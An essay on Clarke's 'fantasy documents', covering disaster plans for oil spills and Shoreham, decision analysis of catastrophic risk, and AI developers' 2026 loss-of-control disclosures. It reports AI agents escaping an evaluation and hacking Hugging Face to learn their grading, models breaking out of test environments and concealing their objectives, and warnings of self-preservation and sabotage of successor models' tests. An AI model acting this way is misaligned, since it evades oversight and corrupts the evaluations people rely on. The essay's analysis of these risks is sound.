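Some extreme outcomes survive this screening and get a detailed plan, often because a regulator demands one. The sociologist Lee Clarke began studying oil spill plans in 1989, after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. In the public library of Valdez, the port where the trans-Alaska pipeline ends, Clarke found that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, Clarke recalls telling a former oil worker in an Anchorage bar that the plans "read like fantasy documents". The phrase became the central idea of Clarke's 1999 book.

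### How a fantasy document comes about

A fantasy document is a disaster plan that reassures people but could not work. Clarke's *Mission Improbable* starts with an organization that wants to run something dangerous and must convince outsiders that it could cope with the worst accident. Nobody has experience of such an accident, but if the organization admitted this, it might not get permission to operate.

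The planners therefore look for a familiar problem they know how to solve, and treat the catastrophe as a larger version of it. Electric utilities, for example, often deal with storms, so they base their plans for a nuclear accident on methods that worked in natural disasters. Guillén (2001), who reviewed the book for *Administrative Science Quarterly*, considers this perhaps its key contribution. The comparison makes uncertainty, in which nobody can predict the damage or knows what would help, look like a manageable and therefore acceptable risk.

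In Clarke's account, these plans come out of conflicts among companies, regulators, local governments, courts and protest groups, and the people who make the promises may believe them. The same pressure could affect any organization that must show it can handle a disaster it has never faced, whether it runs oil wells, a large bank or an advanced AI system.

### Mail after a nuclear war

The US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war specified who would replace managers who died and what transport would be available. When a congressional committee examined the plan in the early 1980s, members asked who would be left to write letters or pay bills. These measures would be sensible after a flood, but the planners had assumed that the Postal Service would still have customers after a nuclear war.

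Civil defense planners tested some of their ideas. In December 1958, Operation Chico moved about 500 families from Solano County, California, to the city of Chico, where local households put them up for a night. The organizers could check the route, the registration desks and the meals. But a planned trip by 500 families is poor evidence of what would happen if a whole region fled an attack. The exercise might have helped a distant town that only had to take in refugees, since that is much closer to what the organizers tested.

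### The evacuation plan for Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) finished building the Shoreham nuclear plant in 1984. In *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*, Roberts (1986) told a White House colleague that the plant could not get an operating license until somebody prepared an evacuation plan and tested it in an exercise. State and local governments usually write the plan for the area around a plant. GAO's *Unique Features of Shoreham Nuclear Plant Emergency Planning* (1986) reports that they declined to do so at Shoreham, so LILCO wrote it. Suffolk County had concluded in 1983 that its residents could not evacuate safely.

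Moving hundreds of thousands of people off Long Island would take a long time even if everyone stayed calm, and emergency workers might go home to look after their own families. Opponents raised many such problems before a Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensing board, including a possible strike by LILCO's employees. In April 1985 the board decided many of the disputed questions in LILCO's favor. But it also found that the company had no legal authority to carry out important parts of the plan, according to a later commission decision.

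LILCO held the exercise in February 1986, although the county had tried to block it with a local law that carried criminal penalties. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which usually judges whether the planning around a plant is adequate, made no overall finding. The legal question was whether the exercise had revealed flaws that ruled out what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission called "reasonable assurance that protective measures can and will be taken". This standard is demanding because a company with enough buses and trained staff might still depend on officials who refuse to take part.

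Shoreham cost $6 billion and never entered commercial operation, largely because of public opposition. That makes it an awkward example for Clarke, since LILCO's plan did not reassure the people it was supposed to protect. No accident tested how many people LILCO could have moved, but the board still found that the company lacked the authority its plan relied on.

### The plan for Prince William Sound

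Alyeska, the company that ran the Alaska pipeline for seven oil companies, had promised to respond first to any spill in Prince William Sound. Clarke's *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* describes Alyeska's 1987 plan as 248 pages long, perhaps two-thirds of them maps and equipment lists. The plan had one scenario for a spill of 4,000 barrels and another for 200,000. State regulators had insisted on the larger scenario, which took up two pages and began by calling such a spill "highly unlikely".

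The Exxon Valdez lost about 260,000 barrels in March 1989, so the larger scenario was close to the right size. Its other assumptions were much less accurate:

| | Plan for 200,000 barrels | What happened in 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Winds of 5 knots, seas below 5 feet | Calm for two days, then winds of 70 miles an hour |
| Floating barriers (boom) | At the ship within 5 hours | Around the ship after about 35 hours |
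| Chemicals to disperse the oil | No estimate of the time needed | 4,000 gallons on hand, nearly 500,000 needed |
| Coordination | Every agency knows its role | Officials were unwilling to decide on their own |

The planners assumed lighter winds for the large spill than for the small one. They also expected crews to recover 65% of the oil from the sea and the shore. Clarke later wrote that no response to a spill on open water had ever recovered even 20%. Clarke thought the planners had taken their assumptions from small spills in fairly sheltered water, where a cleanup can succeed, and barely changed them for a large one.

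Some people in Alaska thought the plan was sound and that Alyeska had carried it out badly, and there is evidence for this. The only barge that could carry boom to the ship was empty because Alyeska was about to replace it, and reloading it took hours while the sea was still calm. But a faster response could not have made up for Alyeska having less than 1% of the chemicals it needed. Clarke also doubts that any amount of boom could have contained so large a slick.

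The plan for the smaller spill set a six-hour deadline for protecting the salmon hatchery at Sawmill Bay, but for several days no major organization protected it. Local fishers pooled their money, bought containment boom from as far away as Japan and Europe, and kept the oil out of the bay.

### BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico

Congress responded to the Alaskan spill with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which requires companies that drill offshore to plan for a worst-case spill. On April 20, 2010, BP lost control of a well in the Gulf of Mexico. An explosion killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon rig, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

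BP's regional plan assumed a flow of 250,000 barrels a day, far more than the roughly 60,000 that the well released at first, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Incident Specific Preparedness Review* (2011). The plan listed ships with a claimed capacity to skim 492,000 barrels a day, eight times the actual flow, but responders skimmed about 3% of the oil. They burned another 5% and dispersed 8% with chemicals. Devices that engineers designed after the blowout captured about 17%, more than any other method.

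British pandemic planners failed partly because their scenario for a new disease was too small. BP's scenario was large enough, but its figure for how much oil skimmers could collect was a theoretical capacity that regulators accepted as a planning standard. The Coast Guard's reviewers found the standard "highly inaccurate and unreliable". Ships also had to stay at least five miles from the well for safety, and companies were only required to plan for a 30-day blowout.

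The rules did not require BP to explain how it would stop the flow at the seabed. If the crew could not shut off the oil, the plan said, BP would "assemble a team of technical experts". ExxonMobil's plan contained the same sentence, as members of Congress pointed out at a hearing of the House Subcommittee on Energy and Environment, *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (2010). One contractor had written the plans of five major oil companies, and about 90% of the content was identical. Joe Barton, a Republican who otherwise defended the companies, objected to a plan that amounted to "cross your fingers and hope a blowout preventer works". (A blowout preventer is the equipment on top of a well that is supposed to seal it in an emergency.)

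Staff of the president's commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill found that BP had no tested way to stop a deepwater blowout except drilling a relief well, which takes months (quoted in Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides*, 2010). The industry already knew that a blowout could happen and be slow to stop, because one in the Gulf in 1979 had lasted nearly ten months.

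CBS News' *BP's Spill Contingency Plans Vastly Inadequate* reports that the plan also mentioned walruses, which do not live in the Gulf, and listed a wildlife expert who had died four years earlier. These errors did little harm, but they suggest that nobody at BP or the regulator had read the plan closely. BP's spokesman replied that many parts of the response had worked well. The plan complied with federal rules, so the regulators share the blame. The Coast Guard, which would have to direct the response, could have commented on the plan but never reviewed it.

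### Fantasy after the disaster

Officials can also write fantasy documents after a disaster. In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, Birkland (2009) argues that many "lessons learned" reports exist to prove that somebody in authority has done something. It is hard to test whether anyone has learned from a disaster, and people generally ignore the reports after publication.

In *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*, Birkland describes several ways that learning from a disaster fails. Governments may change policy without investigating, as the United States did when it passed the Patriot Act soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They may publish an investigation that states the obvious or protects officials, as Birkland thinks the White House report on Hurricane Katrina did. They may investigate and then make unrelated changes.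 Even a careful investigation can lead to nothing because of cost or bureaucratic delay. Birkland's example of success is the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, after which NASA inspected heat shields much more closely and tried to prevent damage from falling foam.

The British report on Exercise Cygnus does not fit Birkland's idea, because it was frank about the weaknesses. The minister's later assurance to Parliament about the lessons is closer to it.

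People can also learn a real lesson too narrowly. After the Exxon Valdez spill, the industry made tankers safer, but commission member Terry Garcia told National Geographic (2011) that the industry and the government were "like an army always preparing for the last war". In 2010, the government's spill plan for southeast Louisiana still had a tanker collision as its worst case. Its blowout scenario assumed at most 20,000 barrels a day, a third of the initial flow from BP's well.

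### Is a bad plan better than none?

Guillén mainly criticizes Clarke for wavering over what fantasy documents do. In some passages they seem to have no effect on how an organization works, while in others they make it less vigilant and so add to the danger. Guillén suspects the second view is correct. Alyeska may be an example. The company weakened its dedicated spill team in the early 1980s, apparently because it had grown confident that the system was safe, though that confidence may not have come from the plan.

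It is also difficult to tell a fantasy document from an honest plan that turns out badly. Planners may believe what they write in a fantasy document, and bad luck can defeat a good plan, so neither motive nor failure settles the matter. A fairer test is whether the planners could have discovered the problem beforehand. Alyeska could have compared its stock of chemicals with the amount a large spill would need, and BP could have tested equipment for capturing oil at the seabed. Nobody could have checked a plan to rebuild society after a nuclear war in this way, so the honest course would have been to admit that the plan was a guess.

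Planning can help even when the written plan fails. Many responders told the Coast Guard's reviewers that the command system worked as intended in the Gulf, and the reviewers saw signs of experience from earlier spills and exercises. They also noted that drawing up local spill plans is one of the few ways the Coast Guard gets to know state and local officials. It came under more political pressure during the spill where it had neglected those contacts. The commission's staff praised the inventiveness of BP and the government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, government praised for inventive response to oil spill* (2010).

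Some of this evidence comes from people judging their own work, and the inventive response still took 87 days to stop the oil. But it is plausible that people who have met and practiced together will improvise better. Clarke also describes several disasters in which realistic plans reduced the harm. The benefit of planning comes from the meetings and exercises, so a company that buys a standard plan from a contractor may miss most of it.

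### Signs of a workable plan

The best sign that a plan can work is a capacity measured in realistic conditions. For an oil spill, that means how much oil crews have recovered from rough water and how many days they could continue. A list of ships and their theoretical capacity is much weaker evidence. The fourth test, whether anyone has tested the response, should require more than a tabletop discussion.

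A workable plan also gives its assumptions in enough detail for an outsider to change them and see how the result changes. Readers of Alyeska's plan could at least see that the large-spill scenario assumed light winds, and could ask what would happen in a storm. BP gave regulators its figure of 250,000 barrels a day without the method or data behind it, so they could not check it. Clarke recommends seeking out critics who do not depend on the organization, even though some may want it to fail.

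Finally, someone needs both the legal power to act and permission to use it without waiting. LILCO lacked the legal power. In Alaska, officials with formal responsibilities hesitated, and one person close to the case compared them to an airline pilot who loses an engine and radios the chief executive for instructions. An exercise can expose this problem if the organizers require participants to make decisions themselves and leave out some senior people.

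An organization whose plan has all these features may still have to admit that most of the damage would be beyond repair. *Mission Improbable* (Clarke, 2001) concludes that society would be safer if organizations acknowledged such limits. If regulators in Alaska had known that crews would probably recover less than a fifth of a large spill, they would have had a stronger reason to spend money on keeping tankers off the rocks.

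## When is it reasonable to leave a catastrophe out?

Sometimes an organization has a good reason to leave a catastrophe out of its plan. Planners choose between options, and an outcome matters to the choice only if it makes one option better or worse than another. Some catastrophes, however terrible, don't change how the options compare.

### The bakery and the bomb

Suppose a bakery can afford either to open a second shop or to renovate its first. The owner guesses there is a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would destroy the town and the whole business, worth $2 million.

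| | No war (99%) | War (1%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a second shop | Gain $100,000 | Lose $2 million | $79,000 |
| Renovate the first | Gain $60,000 | Lose $2 million | $39,400 |

The second shop is better by $39,600. If the owner had ignored the war, it would have been better by $40,000, so the decision is the same. The $2 million disappears when the owner subtracts one row from the other, and so would a loss of $2 trillion. If the two options gain a and b in normal times, and a catastrophe with probability p costs the same under both, the difference between them is

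(1 − p) × (a − b).

The formula doesn't include the size of the catastrophe, and p can shrink the difference but can't reverse it. The owner can therefore leave the war out even though nobody knows how likely it is or how bad it would be.

The argument requires the catastrophe to be equally likely and equally bad under every option, and it depends on which options the owner has written down. If the owner added a third row for a shelter under the shop, its entry in the war column would be different, and the war would no longer cancel out. An owner who never thinks of the shelter will conclude that the war is irrelevant.

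### Leaving it to someone else

The owner may still be right not to look for that third row. A bakery can't negotiate with other nuclear powers or run a warning system, as a government can. Thinking about the war also takes time that the owner could spend on the business. If a day spent this way costs $500 and has a 1 in 100 chance of turning up a precaution worth $10,000, the expected benefit is only $100.

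This division of labor works only if the other body has taken on the job and can do it without the bakery's help. LILCO's evacuation plan, for example, relied on officials who had refused to take part. An organization that leaves a catastrophe to another body should at least be able to name the team responsible.

Milder versions of a catastrophe also need separate treatment. A nuclear war on another continent might cut off a town's grain and electricity but leave the town standing, and a bakery with a generator and a month's flour would do better than one without them. American Airlines could not change the chance of a pandemic, but it could decide how much cash to hold when one came. Buying back shares and saving the money would have led to different results in a pandemic, so the possibility of one was relevant to choosing between them.

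### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Another reason to leave out remote catastrophes is that they could otherwise dominate every decision. The economist Martin Weitzman expressed this problem mathematically in his "dismal theorem", which he applied to global warming in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

The theorem concerns risks with fat tails, meaning that worse outcomes become rarer only slowly. In a simplified version, a $1 billion disaster has a 1 in 100 chance, a $10 billion disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance, and each further step is ten times worse and ten times rarer. Every step adds $10 million to the expected loss, so the total is infinite if losses have no upper limit. If each step were instead 100 times rarer, the steps would add $10 million, $1 million, $100,000 and so on, and the total would stay below $12 million.

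An infinite expected loss is useless for planning because it would justify spending everything on the catastrophe and could not help a planner choose between two such catastrophes.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal. But in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. Nordhaus (2010) explained that the infinite result requires both fat tails and unlimited exposure to loss. If the harm has a ceiling, the expected loss is finite. Weitzman (2011) was far more committed to the basic ideas about fat tails than to the technicalities.

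If a planner sets a ceiling of $1,000 trillion on the loss from the worst outcome, preventing a one-in-a-trillion chance of it is worth $1,000, and preventing a 1% chance is worth $10 trillion. The planner can therefore reasonably ignore the first chance but not the second. But someone has to choose the ceiling. A planner who counts all the future generations that extinction would prevent might set it millions of times higher, and very small probabilities would matter again.

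### When the choice changes the risk

The case for leaving a catastrophe out is much weaker when the organization could cause it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, rejects the idea that building AI means accepting "some fixed, random probability of disaster". He argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Anthropic was founded on this belief and has an interest in promoting it. But any developer that spends money on making its systems controllable must think the spending has some effect.

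Suppose a developer can release a new system now or test it for another six months. The delay would cost $3 billion in profit and halve the risk of an accident that would cost the world $1 trillion.

| | Control holds | Control is lost | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 99%: gain $20 billion | 1%: lose $1 trillion | $9.8 billion |
| Test for six months | 99.5%: gain $17 billion | 0.5%: lose $1 trillion | $11.9 billion |

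A planner who leaves out loss of control will release the system now and believe the company is $3 billion better off. When loss of control is included, testing first is better by $2.1 billion. The delay is worth its cost if it cuts the chance of disaster by at least about 0.3 percentage points. These results count harm to everyone, but the company itself could lose no more than it owns.

All the figures are invented, and the effect of a delay is the hardest to estimate. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety research. Amodei thinks the same delay in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then.

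Developers also can't leave the job to the state, as the bakery can, because they know that nobody is doing it yet. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development, which they wrote do not yet exist. By September, AI executives were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

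### Would rivals build it anyway?

Developers respond to the second table by arguing that if one company tests for six more months, a competitor will release a similar system in the meantime, so the world faces the same risk and the careful company loses its lead. Anthropic used a version of this argument in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. According to Quartz's (2026) summary of the company's view, a pause by a single lab would change who leads the field without creating the wider deliberation that is needed. A slowdown might also let "the least cautious actors catch up", according to a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Should AI companies pause frontier AI development to assess risk* (2026). Amodei adds that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian governments.

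If this is right, the probability of losing control is the same in both rows, so the catastrophe cancels out again. But that requires several things to be true.

Rivals must be able to build equally dangerous systems at about the same time. This is plausible for the few leading American companies. It is less certain for countries, and *America First*, an essay on Substack, questions whether China would overtake the United States if only the US slowed down.

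The risk must also stay the same when one developer drops out. Suppose three developers each have an independent 1% chance of losing control of their systems. The chance that at least one does is about 3%. If one company stops and the others carry on as before, it falls to about 2%. For the total to stay at 3%, the risk at each remaining company would have to rise to about 1.5%, perhaps because they hired the staff and bought the chips that the first one gave up. The argument is stronger if the danger comes almost entirely from whichever company first builds a sufficiently powerful system, because one of the remaining companies would still get there first.

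Finally, rivals and governments must not react to what the organization does. Amodei calls a pause infeasible, but also says that rivals become much more interested in a safety practice once recruits tell them it is why they chose Anthropic, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". These positions are hard to reconcile, because if the race to the top works even partly, rivals' behavior is not fixed. Amodei answers that the effect is stronger for a company in the lead, which is a reason to keep up.

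There is little direct evidence on how rivals would respond to a real slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX reacted favorably to Amodei's September proposal (Karpf, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026), but expressing approval does not require them to slow down. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin, Council on Foreign Relations) explains why competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. By contrast, *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a LessWrong post, expects a huge impact on the world if the company stopped alone. Altman said that a security breach in July had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026), so a developer can stop for a while without waiting for the others.

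In a prisoner's dilemma, the term used in that headline, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both slow down. Developers may be in a slightly easier position. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic says it expects that it would pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company in a true prisoner's dilemma would keep racing even then. If the statement is sincere, the company lacks a way to check on its rivals, and inspectors could in principle provide one.

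The argument about rivals is also mainly about whether to build a system at all. It is much weaker against precautions that only slightly reduce a developer's lead, such as better isolating the computers on which it tests new models. Anthropic has taken some steps alone. For example, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate and compares the company to a driver who slows down slightly in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

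Even if rivals would do the same thing anyway, a developer could not reasonably drop loss of control from its plans. Like the airline, it could not change the chance of the disaster but could prepare for one. A company that expects a competitor to lose control of an AI system should work out in advance how to protect its own computers and whom to call.

### The skeptics' case

A developer might also give loss of control little weight because it thinks that outcome is very unlikely. The best-known argument for this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because people and companies took time to adopt them. They expect people to stay in control of AI as a tool, without drastic policies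 or technical breakthroughs. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They recommend making society resilient to many kinds of shocks.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and give no probabilities. This limits how far their essay can justify leaving a catastrophe out, because someone could agree with them about the most likely future and still see a 1% chance of disaster. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan said the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) is more dismissive and cites the group's research against the idea that recursive self-improvement would produce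 an all-powerful system.

The incidents of summer 2026 tested the skeptics' view. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing. But they think the incidents support their claim that dangerous behavior will become obvious while AI is still far from able to do serious harm, because the agents were bad at hiding their traces and known methods of control would have stopped them.

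Amodei draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same incident, arguing that a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could have caused catastrophic damage, and that such a swarm might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. The disagreement is partly about how fast AI will improve and partly about whether companies will act on the warning. The British government's response to Exercise Cygnus suggests that a clear warning may not be enough.

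The skeptics' view should still affect how much a developer spends. If the chance of losing control in the second table were 0.01% instead of 1%, halving it would prevent about $50 million of expected harm, far too little to justify a six-month delay that costs $3 billion. A developer that gave the skeptical figure 90% weight and the 1% figure 10% would put the chance at about 0.11%, and halving it would prevent about $545 million of expected harm. The delay would still cost too much, but the developer should pay for any equally effective control method that costs less than $545 million. Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to invest in such methods.

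## What do AI developers tell investors about loss of control?

An AI developer that believes it could lose control of its systems has to decide what to tell investors. Before first selling shares to the US public, a company must file a prospectus with the SEC, on a form called the S-1, that includes a section on risk factors. Two companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI, made such filings public in 2026. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, filed in May, three months after buying the AI company xAI. Anthropic's prospectus followed on October 26.

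OpenAI has also been preparing to sell shares. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that OpenAI's S-1 would be public by the time Anthropic set its share price. It was not yet public on September 10, when Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how each company's lawyers would word a warning about the end of civilization. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have been publicly traded for years and describe their risks in annual reports.

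### SpaceX's risk factors

SpaceX presents itself to investors largely as an AI company. It estimates that AI makes up 93% of the $28.5 trillion market open to it, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, AI brought in about a sixth of the company's revenue and accounted for three-quarters of its capital spending.

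The prospectus in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 1, has 38 pages of risk factors. SpaceX warns that xAI's Grok models could produce false, defamatory or illegal content, and that others could use them for cyberattacks. It reports investigations into claims that people used its AI to make sexual images of others without their consent, and of children. It also warns that governments might restrict AI if people come to see it as very disruptive to society.

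None of the 38 pages describes an AI system acting outside human control. The phrase "loss of control" appears, but in a warning about rockets breaking up over populated land. SpaceX comes closest to the subject when it lists "AI deception" among the problems its social media and AI businesses could cause, and when it mentions "other issues related to AI agents" in a passage on computer security.

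Some of SpaceX's plans seem to call for more discussion of loss of control. The company is developing a platform called Macrohard, which is meant to create a software company operated entirely by AI, but in its risk factors it discusses Macrohard only as a joint project with Tesla that could create conflicts of interest. SpaceX also hopes to put AI data centers in orbit, on as many as a million satellites. It warns that the satellites will be hard to reach for repairs, but doesn't discuss how it would stop a system running on them that no longer followed commands.

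SpaceX does discuss human extinction elsewhere in the prospectus, as a reason to settle other planets. It argues that living only on Earth exposes humanity to "existential threats that are unpredictable and uncontrollable on a planetary scale", and says it does not want people to die out as the dinosaurs did. That passage doesn't name AI as one of the threats. Shortly afterward, SpaceX says AI makes the mission more urgent, partly because data centers need more electricity than power grids can easily supply.

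Before the filing, a nonprofit called Guidelight AI Standards helped write a letter warning investors about xAI. Page Hedley, a co-founder of the nonprofit and former OpenAI policy adviser, told WIRED that xAI had the worst safety practices of the frontier developers "nearly across the board". The filing's risk factors contain nothing about loss of control that answers such criticism.

In SpaceX's defense, it filed before OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, as PBS reported. SpaceX may also have unpublished plans. But the omission is harder to excuse than an airline's silence about disease, because losing control of a frontier AI model is not a risk that nearly every company shares.

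### Anthropic's warning

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk factors total 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the passages on loss of control. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people "within our organization" share this concern. It says highly autonomous systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", either because they are misaligned (pursuing goals their developers did not intend) or because they act to preserve themselves.

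Anthropic gives a more specific warning about its own use of Claude. Its Claude models write a large and growing share of the company's code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model doing this work could introduce flaws into the training of later models or result in "models operating outside of our intended controls". If a model with a hidden flaw helped write the tests for its successor, the tests might miss the same flaw, and the engineers would release the successor believing that it had passed.

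Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". This weakens any evidence the company could offer on the fourth test, whether anyone has tested the response, because a good result means less if the model can tell what the testers want to see.

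Anthropic also warns that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate," could cover. As in Shavell's model, the victims would bear whatever the company and its insurers could not pay.

| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | 38 pages | About 94 pages |
| Extinction | A reason to settle other planets | A possible result of advanced AI |
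| AI acting outside human control | Not named | Named, including inside the company |
| Ability to measure alignment | Not discussed | May decline |
| Insurance for an AI catastrophe | Not discussed | May exceed what the industry can provide |

In September, the website The State of AI predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophe as a matter of regulatory exposure, reputational damage and legal liability. Anthropic did write about these risks, but it also named the catastrophe itself.

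### Harm as a cost to shareholders

A risk factor describes harm to the company and its shareholders. SpaceX warns at the start of its list that if any of the risks occurs, the share price could fall and investors could lose some or all of their money. An event that kills people therefore belongs on the list if it could cost the company money through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation.

A risk factor can convey only a limited amount about the size of a disaster, because shareholders lose no more if an AI system kills a million people than if a failed product bankrupts the company.

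In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026), a business dean at Tufts University, objects that Anthropic treats catastrophes, job losses and rogue agents only as potential costs to itself. He wants the company to also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about harm to everyone else. It would explain, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. Chakravorti's register of AI risks has 103 entries, drawn from investigations, court cases, press coverage and technical reports. One entry describes a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud.

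A prospectus exists to warn investors that they might lose money. Chakravorti largely accepts this, and so proposes a separate document. Anthropic would find it harder than most companies to refuse one because it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests with those of the public. Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. Chakravorti complains that these reports describe effort rather than results. But a statement based on harms that have already happened could miss an unprecedented one, much as British planners who used SARS as their model failed to prepare for a larger outbreak.

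The risk of extinction may not affect the choices of an investor who thinks only about money. If AI killed everyone, shares in Anthropic and shares in a supermarket chain would both be worthless, so the possibility gives this investor no reason to prefer either. A smaller disaster, in which Claude shut down hospitals in several countries, could ruin Anthropic and leave the supermarkets open, so a warning about it would be more useful. The State of AI suggested that securities lawyers could call a warning about extinction "either the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error".

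The argument fails for investors who care about more than money. It also assumes that buying shares doesn't change the risk. One person's purchase hardly changes it, but the billions a company raises from all its investors might, if the company uses the money to build more powerful models sooner.

Mowshowitz (2026), in the commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains instead that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and plays down both the danger and what it would give up for safety. Mowshowitz thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible. The criticism fits the filing's warning about extinction better than its warning about Claude's work inside the company. Anthropic presents extinction as a concern that some people have, but in the warning about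 Claude it is direct about whose models could go wrong and how.

### Statements that could be used in court

Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about the risks of AI "may be used against us in litigation". If a Claude model injured people, their lawyers could quote those statements to show that the company had foreseen the danger.

The law therefore gives a company good reason to put a broad warning in its prospectus, because risk factors help it defend against shareholder lawsuits. The company has less reason to write a specific internal memo, which offers less protection against shareholders and may be more useful to injured people who sue.

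Suppose a developer's engineers think there is a 1% chance that a model will cause $5 billion of harm, and the company could remove the risk for $30 million. By law, the company must pay for the harm only if it was negligent. Injured people would have an even chance of proving negligence if nobody had written the estimate down, but they would certainly win if the company had ignored a memo containing it.

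| What the company does | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|
| Never writes the estimate down | $25 million |
| Writes it down and ignores it | $50 million |
| Writes it down and removes the risk | $30 million |

Once the memo exists, the company does best to fix the problem. But it does better still if nobody writes the memo, even though the repair would prevent $50 million of expected harm. This result depends on the negligence rule. Under strict liability, injured people would not need to prove what the company knew, so not writing the memo would also cost $50 million, and the company would have no reason to avoid it.

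This matters for the four tests because naming an outcome in general terms is fairly safe, while giving it an owner, a budget and a test creates the kind of record lawyers look for. It could also make it harder to interpret a danger's absence from a company's documents, since managers may have discussed the danger and chosen not to record it.

Anthropic also warns in its IPO filing that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

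### What Coxon and Hubinger wrote

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 on June 1 as it prepared to sell shares (Anthropic, 2026). On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from the company after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. In a post on X, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Two days later, the post had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

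Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research, replied that Coxon was right. In a post quoted in Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and gave a personal estimate of more than 10% within the next decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet. Since the company publishes policies on dangerous capabilities, Hubinger presumably meant that it has no plan that would reliably prevent the disaster.

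Nolan reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, a third of the annual chance that British officials gave a pandemic. The prospectus passages Nolan quotes contain no probability. They use "could", which would be just as accurate if the chance were one in a million.

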